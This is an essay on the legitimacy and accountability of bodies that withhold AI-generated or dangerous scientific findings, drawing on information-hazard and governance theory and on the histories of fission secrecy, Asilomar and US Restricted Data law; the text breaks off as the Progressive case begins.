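# Who decides which AI-generated knowledge is withheld: the legitimacy and accountability of the deciding bodies

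## The power to withhold a discovery, and what would make it legitimate

Scientists and governments have long withheld some findings because they thought publication would do harm. Physicists tried to do this with nuclear fission in 1939, and the United States government has since done it with weapons physics, patents and cryptography. When AI systems make discoveries, the decision falls to new parties, often the company that runs the system. A withholding body is any person, committee, firm or agency that decides whether a finding is public, restricted or secret. Such a body can censor findings, and outsiders can hardly check how it uses that power because they do not know what it has withheld.

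Suppose a company runs an AI system that answers scientific questions, and a physician asks it for a treatment for a severe viral lung infection. The system names a compound that stops the virus from entering lung cells and explains why it works. The explanation includes the mutations that would let the virus escape the compound, two of which would also make it spread faster. The answer therefore contains both a treatment and instructions for making the virus more dangerous. Removing those instructions would also remove much of the evidence for the treatment, so someone has to decide how much of the answer to release.

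The system in the example is an oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and examines how far people could keep such a system under control. An oracle affects the world only through the people who read its answers, so whoever decides which answers the public sees controls most of what the system can do for anyone. Many AI systems now also run code or operate other software, but the decision whether to publish their findings is the same.

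The physician's answer poses what *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In Bostrom's terms, the list of mutations is a data hazard, because the harm comes from the specific details. The idea that escape from this compound and faster spread go together is an idea hazard, since a trained virologist might need nothing more. Even if every piece were already in the literature, pointing to the combination would still be an attention hazard. A company that publishes the compound and deletes the list therefore removes the data hazard but may still reveal the idea.

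Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. This gives a withholding body a reasonable argument for hiding its decisions as well as the findings, but if it hides all its decisions, nobody outside will know there is anything to question.

### Danger, doubt and advantage

A body may withhold a finding because the finding is dangerous, because it may be wrong, or because secrecy gives the body a commercial or political advantage. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, which separates danger from doubt. If the compound does not work, publishing it could still hurt people, since doctors might prescribe it in place of something better. Testing the compound would address that harm, while addressing danger means restricting who sees the mutations. When the motive is advantage, the company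 may want to file a patent first, or a ministry may want its own soldiers protected before anyone else's.

The reasons for withholding a discovery also stop applying at different times. Doubt about a result ends once someone has checked it, which usually requires letting more people read it. Danger shrinks once a countermeasure exists, and secrecy becomes much less useful once other researchers make the same discovery independently. Competitive advantage remains a reason for as long as the holder benefits from secrecy. A body that states its reason therefore gives some indication of when it should stop withholding, which is one reason to be suspicious of a body that refuses to state it.

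Protecting an advantage can pass for preventing danger partly because the term "information hazard" covers both. Bostrom's list of these hazards includes the competitiveness hazard, the risk that a rival grows stronger by learning something, and the intellectual property hazard, the risk that another firm obtains what one's own firm knows. These risks are real for the firm that faces them. Bostrom even grants that a fugitive faces an information hazard, from his own point of view, when the police might learn where he is. A company can therefore truthfully call publication hazardous without disclosing that the hazard is to its market share.

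The facts behind the safety and commercial reasons for withholding also overlap. In the example, a malicious virologist could exploit the same mechanism that a competitor would copy. The same documents therefore support both reasons, and an outsider who cannot read them cannot tell which reason led to the decision. Doubt about the finding is an even easier pretext, because "further validation" sounds prudent and has no natural deadline.

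Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the chief source of power for many insiders, and that it is no surprise when they see publication as a threat to national security. These insiders may sincerely believe what they say about danger. Keeping information secret for advantage can also be acceptable, and Bostrom counts trade secrets among the commonly accepted exceptions to openness. But a trade secret gives only the company a reason to keep quiet, whereas a real danger might also give one to an independent researcher who finds the same compound.

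### The right to decide

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has. The company in the example might be popular and well trusted, which would give its release board sociological legitimacy, but that would not show that the board has any right to keep a treatment from the sick.

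The right to rule has two parts in their account. The officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and the people under the rules must have a content-independent reason to comply, one that holds whether or not they think a particular rule is good. An employee who has read the oracle's answer might be convinced that the board is wrong to hold back the compound. If the board is legitimate, she still has some reason to keep silent and press her objection through whatever channel exists. Otherwise, her only reasons to keep silent are her employment contract and the board's argument, which she finds bad.

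Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, so their standard applies to a release board only by analogy. As a strong presumption, it requires the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and it adds conditions on how the institution behaves. They reject state consent alone as a test because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is a better test but still not enough, because weak states often have little practical choice but to agree, and the chain of delegation from voters to the officials making decisions is very long. Worldwide democracy is out of reach because no worldwide political community exists to practise it.

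One condition is minimal moral acceptability, which means that the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. For Buchanan and Keohane, a body that withholds a cure would not automatically fail this condition. They use the term "duty dumping" for assuming that an institution owes people something they need just because it could supply it. Their caution fits a company that merely declines to publish. It fits much less well a body that also forbids others to publish, because such a body is stopping help that would otherwise have arrived.

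The institution must also provide a comparative benefit, meaning one that people could not get without it and that no feasible alternative would clearly improve on. If three other laboratories will reach the same compound within six months, the board's secrecy provides at most six months of safety, and people go without the drug for those six months. The institution must also have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its stated aims and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which was meant to feed Iraqis under sanctions but in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. A board founded to stop biological weapons would fail in the same way if it mostly withheld findings of interest to competitors. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more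 of these conditions it meets, and an institution that falls short on one may still be worth supporting if the alternatives are bad enough.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an institution meets such conditions. Buchanan and Keohane therefore look at whether the institution gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, which is easier to observe. Persistent refusal creates a presumption that the institution is illegitimate, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

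Transparency is awkward for a body whose job is to withhold information, but the company can disclose much about how the board works without revealing the mutations. It can publish who sits on the board, what standard they apply, how many findings they hold and for how long. Buchanan and Keohane call the presumption in favour of transparency very strong but rebuttable, which leaves room for keeping the mutations secret but little room for a secret board. The board's reasoning in a particular case is harder to disclose, because it may be impossible to explain without giving the finding away (and whether that kind of secrecy can be democratic is also disputed). To check that reasoning, someone outside the board has to see the finding and have the power to act.

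### The duty to answer for a decision

In politics, "accountability" is often used as general praise for a responsible official. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism. The second sense is the one that matters for a body that withholds discoveries. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines the mechanism by what one party, the actor, owes another, the forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

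In the example, the release board would have to tell an outside forum what it kept back and why. The forum could ask why the board could not release the compound without the mutations. It would then judge the answer, which could lead to an order to release, the removal of a member, or a public rebuke. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they need not be formal penalties. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds the same parts in Magna Carta, the charter that English barons extracted from their king in 1215. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum, and any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by the threat of armed force.

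Much of what organisations call accountability does not meet this definition. An annual transparency report gives everybody information but does not oblige the board to answer to anyone in particular. Consulting patient groups before a decision may improve the decision, but Bovens classes it as participation, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. A chief executive who can overrule the board controls it, but the board is accountable to her only if it has to explain its conduct to her.

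Bovens also points out that organisations face several forums at once, each with its own criteria. A court would ask whether the board acted lawfully, a parliamentary committee whether the policy was wise, fellow virologists whether the risk assessment was sound, and patients why it took so long. Forums can also struggle to determine who is responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Perhaps a software filter flagged the oracle's answer, a safety employee passed it upward, the board voted three to two, and the legal department then held the file for a year. A forum can hold the company responsible as a whole, or its head, or every board member equally, or each person for what that person did. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate and thinks collective blame suits only special circumstances, such as small bodies that decide as a group. A five-person release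 board might qualify.

Accountability also faces a practical obstacle. Kun notes that a forum can often learn the details only if the actor cooperates, and that disclosure for accountability may conflict with safety and intellectual property. The company is keeping the finding secret on those same grounds, so it can also cite them to refuse disclosure to the forum reviewing that decision. The forum would then have to rely on the board's account of the finding.

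### Right answers from the wrong body

A board can be accurate and still illegitimate. Suppose the company's chief executive appoints five excellent virologists, and over ten years they never misjudge a finding. Nobody outside the firm authorised them or can replace them, and people whose treatment depends on their vote have never heard of them. Their record is a good reason to ask their advice, but it does not give them the right to make decisions that bind others. Nobody else can confirm that record either, because the board keeps the evidence locked away.

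An elected legislature could create the board by statute, with a clear mandate and a fair appointment procedure, but exempt it from court review and from reporting to anyone. The board would then have an authority the virologists lacked, but it would be accountable to nobody. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an institution that cannot be questioned gradually loses its claim to be obeyed, so a board that starts out legitimate may not remain so. Making it accountable to the wrong people would not solve the problem. Their example is the World Bank, which has long answered much more to its biggest donor countries than to the people its decisions affect. A release board that reports faithfully to the company's investors would be in a similar position.

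Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates existing arrangements for governing AI on both legitimacy and accountability. Rost judges legitimacy by whether decisions are justified publicly in terms that the people under them could reasonably accept, which is a narrower test than Buchanan and Keohane's. For accountability, Rost uses Bovens's conditions and looks for an independent forum and a record of enforcement. The ratings, from best to worst, are strong, adequate, strained and failing.

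| Arrangement graded by Rost | Legitimacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring software in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained |
| US Food and Drug Administration rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | Strained | Adequate |
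| Voluntary safety commitments of AI laboratories | Failing | Failing |

The UK institute rates higher for accountability than for legitimacy. A ministerial decision created it, without legislation, but it publishes evaluations and faces questions from a parliamentary committee. The laboratories rate lowest because they define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results themselves, and don't have to justify their decisions to any other body. Unless a law required otherwise, the company with the oracle would belong with the laboratories. None of the six arrangements rates higher for legitimacy than for accountability, so Rost's sample contains no real counterpart to the statutory board that answers to nobody. Rost made these judgements alone, using a framework he designed, and offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. Also, none of the six arrangements exists mainly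 to decide which discoveries the public may read.

### Two ways to be wrong

A body that decides whether to withhold a discovery can make two errors. Wrongful withholding is keeping back what it should publish, as when patients die without a drug that works and the mutations would have helped no attacker. Wrongful release is publishing what it should keep back, as when someone uses the mutations to cause harm. A body that compromises badly can make both errors at once. If the company publishes the compound but deletes the warning about escape mutations, doctors do not learn when the drug will fail, and a skilled reader may still work out the mutations.

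A wrongful release is easier to notice than a wrongful decision to withhold. A release may cause an outbreak that investigators can trace to named people. If a board withholds a treatment for an existing infection, the resulting deaths look ordinary, and no one blames the board because no one else knows the treatment exists. A board that fears blame will therefore lean towards secrecy even if its members care equally about both errors. Bostrom gives a reason to resist this tendency, arguing that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. How many mistakes of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other depends partly on numbers, which outsiders cannot see if the board keeps its decisions secret.

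Whether the withholding body is a group of physicists, a government department or an AI company, the same questions bring out what kind of power it has:

- Who decides, and who chose them?
- By what authority do they decide, and by what standard: danger, doubt or advantage?
- Who can object, and can that person see enough of the finding to argue about it?
- When does the secrecy end, and does it lapse by itself or only when the body chooses?
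- Who may use the finding in the meantime? The company that keeps the physician's answer from the public can go on developing the drug.

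## Scientists who withheld their own findings: fission in 1939 and Asilomar in 1975

The physicists who made findings about nuclear fission were the first to withhold them. No government asked them to, and when one of them sought help from the United States government in 1940, officials left the matter to the scientists. Biologists also restrained themselves in 1974, over genetic engineering, but they postponed experiments rather than withholding results they already had.

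### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium, when a neutron strikes it. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split further nuclei in a growing chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the campaign from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), and found that leading British physicists thought scientific secrecy an alien idea. They also had scientific grounds for doubt, because Szilard's scheme depended on a nuclear process that nobody had yet observed, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explained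 to Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

The news of fission in January 1939 suggested a possible way to produce a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard was by then in New York, where Enrico Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. When Szilard suggested secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

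On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work in Paris. He said that some physicists in New York had discussed holding back publications, that they had reached no conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they did. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered making a much stronger proposal, that nobody publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Fermi wrote to Paris on 4 February and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published evidence in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

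The Columbia group had found the same thing independently and had just sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, wanted to stop their publication. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority, which meant a majority of the three men in the room. He asked the journal to wait, and after the French paper appeared he agreed to put the question to George Pegram, the physicist who administered the group's work.

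While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on 31 March to propose that authors send papers to journals as usual. The journals would record who had found what first, but delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, the authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, so that members of the pact could still use one another's results. Szilard also saw this as a way to put pressure on the French. He argued that if Columbia held firm, its physicists could read Joliot-Curie's results while Joliot-Curie could not read theirs.

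The scheme won a good deal of support. Two prominent British physicists promised to back it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that it could work but agreed to join. A group in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium promised to withhold future papers.

Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported the Washington work. Szilard answered that the neutrons in that work appeared only some seconds after fission and were harmless. Joliot-Curie still chose to publish. According to Weart, the French disliked secrecy in principle and expected power stations much sooner than bombs. They also needed to be first to raise money for reactors. They doubted that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the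 edge of the Columbia group, or that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany. On 19 April, Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest because they wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. This criticism is fair, but it does not address the French point about leaks, and Bohr opposed scientific secrecy on principle.

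Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper prompted official research programmes in both countries. Secrecy would probably have delayed this measurement more than the idea of a chain reaction. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of one within about a week of one another.

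### Breit's committee

Once war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans continued to publish. In late April 1940 Szilard raised the matter at a meeting of the US government's uranium committee. An admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

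Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his paper calculating how a reactor of uranium and carbon might work. He also used the paper to bargain with the government. By Szilard's later account, Albert Einstein told officials that it would appear in due course if they were not interested in the work. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

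Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it promising as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he complied when Pegram then made the same request.

At the end of May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a manuscript about uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not fission easily. Turner argued that in a reactor, uranium-238 would absorb neutrons and change into a new element that would fission easily. That element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that some official move to withhold papers was under way, although the government had declined to act only a month earlier. Turner then asked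 the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

Two weeks later the same journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made element 93, neptunium, which is the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Self-censorship by individual authors could not have stopped this paper, because McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with the fission problem.

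Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised the screening that the Americans had lacked. He worked through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account written by the physicist Henry Smyth in 1945, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it at about the beginning of June. The council set up a Reference Committee of nine scientists to control publication in every field of possible military interest, and Breit headed its subcommittee on uranium.

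An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually posted it to the other members of his subcommittee, collected their comments and told the editor the outcome. The subcommittee let some papers through as innocuous and held others, which went only to a limited number of researchers. Smyth lists Lyman Briggs among its members, and Briggs directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee. Weart is therefore not quite right to describe the review as the work of physicists without government participation.

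Authors kept a claim to priority but had to wait for the credit. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had earlier suggested paying young physicists who held back their work, because someone without a reputation gives up the most by not publishing. The Berkeley chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two letters on their discovery of plutonium, and Bernstein reports in *Secrets* that the details stayed unpublished until after the war. In 1945 Smyth still hoped that scientists whose papers had been withheld would receive proper credit.

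In *Gregory Breit*, a telephone interview with Weart (1975), Breit explained how he had chosen his correspondents. He had trusted people without any official clearance. Szilard had campaigned longest for secrecy, but Breit left him off the body that imposed it because others were prejudiced against him. Breit also had great trouble over the physicist Hans Bethe, whom someone in a high position thought unreliable.

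Smyth calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful. Neither he nor Weart mentions a way for authors to appeal or a date when a hold would lapse. The scheme was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists had gone into war work and had few papers to submit. Wellerstein told Grace that control passed between 1939 and 1943 from individual scientists to the journals, then to civilian agencies and finally to the Army. The people who built the early stages thought the secrecy would be temporary. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021), likewise describes a self-censorship scheme that quickly gave way to formal secrecy, which Congress made permanent after the war.

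### What the silence gained and gave away

Withholding Turner's paper did not keep the idea of plutonium from Germany. Ord reports that German physicists worked it out independently in July 1940, about two months after Turner, and that British physicists followed by early 1941. The publication of McMillan and Abelson's letter did not alert the Soviet programme, which learned of plutonium only in 1943, from spies. Soviet scientists then went back to the letter, which had been in libraries for three years without any of them seeing what it meant.

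Stopping publication could itself reveal that the research was secret. In the best-known account, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had reported in the *Physical Review* in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck, looked through American journals early in 1942 for responses to his work. He found none, and noticed that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Ord tells the story without naming Flerov and dates the Soviet inference to 1940. Any subscriber could have noticed the change, and TIME reported that American journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. It is hard to say how much the inference changed, because Soviet intelligence was also receiving secret British and American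 documents.

The greatest claim for the silence concerns graphite, the form of carbon that reactors use. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons diffuse through it before a nucleus absorbs them. Physicists calculate absorption from this distance, the diffusion length $L$, with the formula

$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ measures how readily the atoms absorb neutrons, $\sigma_s$ how readily they scatter them, and $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume. A short diffusion length therefore means strong absorption. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the standard account: Bothe found about 35 centimetres, where the correct value is about 50, and concluded that graphite would not do. The Germans turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published his figure, the course of the war might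 conceivably have been different.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values and found that Bothe had measured his own graphite reasonably well. The graphite contained boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons.

| Material | Absorption, recalculated (millibarns) | Boron or equivalent (parts per million) |
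|---|---|---|
| Bothe's Siemens graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American graphites considered by Fermi's group | 4.1 to 5.5 | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

Bothe mistakenly attributed the boron's neutron absorption to the carbon, but Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, detected the boron within months. Park and colleagues argue that Germany's real difficulty was getting suitable material. The Americans could make graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke. Siemens had lost its supply of American coke in January 1940, and Fermi's measurement would not have replaced it.

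Publishing the carbon figure might still have encouraged the Germans to look harder for clean graphite, and a Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. But Ord also notes that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. Withholding the figure was a sensible precaution, but the case that it kept Germany from building a reactor is now weak.

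### Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

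That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The organisers invited about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers and some journalists. They did not invite representatives of the technicians who would handle the bacteria or of people living near the laboratories. They limited the agenda to the safety of experiments, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This made it possible to agree in a few days, but it also meant that biologists decided which questions about biology were urgent.

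The participants at Asilomar replaced the pause on experiments with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger its physical barriers had to be and the less able its bacteria should be to survive outside the laboratory. They kept the most dangerous experiments on hold. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines that were binding for the laboratories it funded but voluntary for private companies. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, arranged its own lay review. The institutes relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

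Asilomar restrained experiments rather than publication. Berg's committee named the experiments it feared in a publicly available journal, and no one at the meeting proposed keeping finished results secret. Asilomar is therefore a poor precedent for a body that withholds findings. When scientists put off an experiment, nobody has the result, so nobody can exploit it while others wait. Outsiders can also see what the scientists have given up and argue about whether they should have. Breit's subcommittee, by contrast, already had the results and let selected physicists use them. A company whose AI system has already produced a dangerous answer is in the same position as the subcommittee. Asilomar would be a better guide to the earlier decision of whether to ask the system that kind of question at all.

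### Whether consent is enough

Voluntary restraint seems to avoid the problem of legitimacy. If scientists agree to withhold their own work, nobody has censored them, so nobody needs authority over them. This argument works well for Szilard's own paper on reactors, which he chose to withhold and had no obligation to publish.

The other scientists agreed less freely. Anderson was a student, and the people asking him to hold his thesis were senior to him. Turner agreed after Szilard had given him the impression that there was an official policy. Fermi gave way first to two colleagues who outvoted him and then to his administrator. Breit's scheme depended mainly on the consent of journal editors. The *Physical Review* handled almost every important American physics paper, so a paper could be withheld even if its author had promised nothing, and the author had no comparable journal in the country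 to send it to.

Even if all the scientists involved agree to withhold a finding, they can consent only for themselves. They can give up credit for a discovery, but they cannot agree on a patient's behalf to go without it. In 1939, the people who might die in an atomic explosion had not agreed to either publication or silence, and neither had those who might gain from cheap power or medical uses of the research. In 1974, laboratory technicians and their neighbours bore much of the risk of an escape, and patients stood to lose if the pause delayed a treatment.

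The physicists had a partial excuse for not consulting the public. They could not have done so about plutonium without also telling Germany, and when Szilard turned to the government, which could at least claim to represent the public, it would not act. The biologists did not have this excuse. The danger they feared was already in print, so they could have invited technicians and local residents to Asilomar without revealing anything.

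A pact that depends on consent is also fragile. In 1939 one group's refusal was enough to defeat the pact, because that group had the same finding and could publish it. The chance of such a refusal grows with the number of groups. Joliot-Curie's condition that an agreement cover every capable laboratory was reasonable, but no voluntary agreement could have met it while some of those laboratories were in Germany. By the summer of 1940 the American pact could survive a lapse like McMillan and Abelson's, since France was falling and few physicists still wanted to argue against it. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

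To hold in calmer times, a pact to withhold findings needs some power over scientists who refuse to join, such as control of journals, research money or the criminal law. The other scientists' consent cannot justify using that power against them.

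## Atomic secrecy in the United States: findings restricted from the moment they exist

Congress gave the United States government power over scientists who would not keep quiet voluntarily. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear work from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission but kept the Army's rigid wartime controls on information, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification. The Act called the protected information Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act and is still in force. The Department of Energy is now in charge of the secrecy.

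### What the law covers

The 1954 Act, which the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) reproduces in part, defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category. The definition has hardly changed since 1946, when no other country had tested an atomic bomb and little about atomic energy was public.

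The definition covers data no matter who produced it. For other national security secrets, a presidential order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, gives the example of a citizen who thinks of a nuclear weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because the restriction applies as soon as the information exists, before any official has seen it.

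The department's own rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR Part 1045, 2018), soften this doctrine. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification has ruled on it. The director may classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt. The director must also consider the benefits of release, such as the information's value to public debate and economic growth. The rules presume that basic science is open and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are secret. Officials may not use classification to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

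Private discoveries have a further safeguard, which the department adopted in 1998 after public interest groups objected to classifying them at all. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision publicly. It is unclear when a private discovery becomes secret, because the statute appears to cover it at once while the rule requires a senior official's decision. A physicist could not safely publish while waiting for that decision, because anyone who wants to release material that may contain Restricted Data must first submit it to the department for review.

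### How information leaves the category

Section 142 of the Act (42 U.S.C. § 2162) requires the government to keep Restricted Data under continuous review and to determine "from time to time" which of it can be published without undue risk. In practice, the department reviews its classification guides, the manuals that list what is secret, at least once every five years. If the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree to its release. The two departments can also move such information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which, despite its name, is still classified.

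Restricted Data has no expiry date. Many other classified documents become public automatically after a set period, but Restricted Data can become public only if an authorised official acts. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), which Congress moved from an older part of federal law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Energy to have the department's national security documents checked for Restricted Data before their release. It also bars the Secretary from applying automatic declassification where that could release such data.

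Information stays classified even after it leaks. If the leak is credible enough, the department will consider declassifying the information, but until it is declassified, people with authorised access must not confirm that it is accurate or that it is classified.

Anyone may propose that the department declassify information, but the proposal must describe the information, which is hard for a person who has never seen it. People with access to the information may challenge its classification and should get a first response within 60 days. In both cases, an official of the same department makes the final decision. The interagency panel that hears appeals about other national security secrets has no power over Restricted Data.

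In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. Because the secrecy comes from the statute, the data would have stayed secret if Part 1045 had expired, but private discoverers would have lost the 1998 safeguard. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after adverse comments, but an identical proposal was still pending (Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026).

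### Companies that accepted the restriction

In laser fusion, lasers compress and heat a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. Some of the physics is relevant to hydrogen bombs. A private company, KMS Fusion, worked on the technique in the early 1970s, and Bryan Siebert, a former director of the Office of Classification, recalled in Secrecy News that the government had considered some of its technology classified. He also called Wikipedia's account of the case "inaccurate in many ways". His recollection suggests, though only weakly, that the government applied the doctrine to a private firm's inventions long before the rule of 1998. It doesn't cover how KMS learned of the restriction or whether the company objected.

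The government also asked for reports from private researchers working on isotope separation, which is used to enrich uranium (to raise the share of the form that fissions easily). In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling "any person" in this field to report any process that had been shown to work, so that the Commission could advise on classification. The notice at least warned inventors that their own results might be secret.

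An Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing a laser method of enriching uranium in 1992. The method, called SILEX, was expected to be cheaper than existing ones and could help make fuel for weapons as well as power stations. The American company USEC bought the rights to develop it in 1996, and the Australian and American governments signed a cooperation agreement in 2000 to allow its use in the United States. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of the process as privately generated Restricted Data.

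The announcement in the Federal Register (2001), the first under the 1998 rule, identifies the companies and the general subject of the secret, "certain elements of the SILEX process", but gives no reasons. An official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision. They had little reason to, since they could go on developing the method. The secrecy may also have kept it from competitors, even though the department's rules forbid classification for that purpose.

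The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a plant in North Carolina to use the process. The Federation of American Scientists and other groups objected because the technology might spread. Silex and its American partner were still developing it in October 2025, when it reached level 6 on the Department of Energy's technology readiness scale. The companies with access continued to build a business on the method while secrecy restricted who else could study it.

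### The Progressive case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, used interviews and public sources to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print it. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens from debating nuclear policy. The government asked a federal court to block publication.

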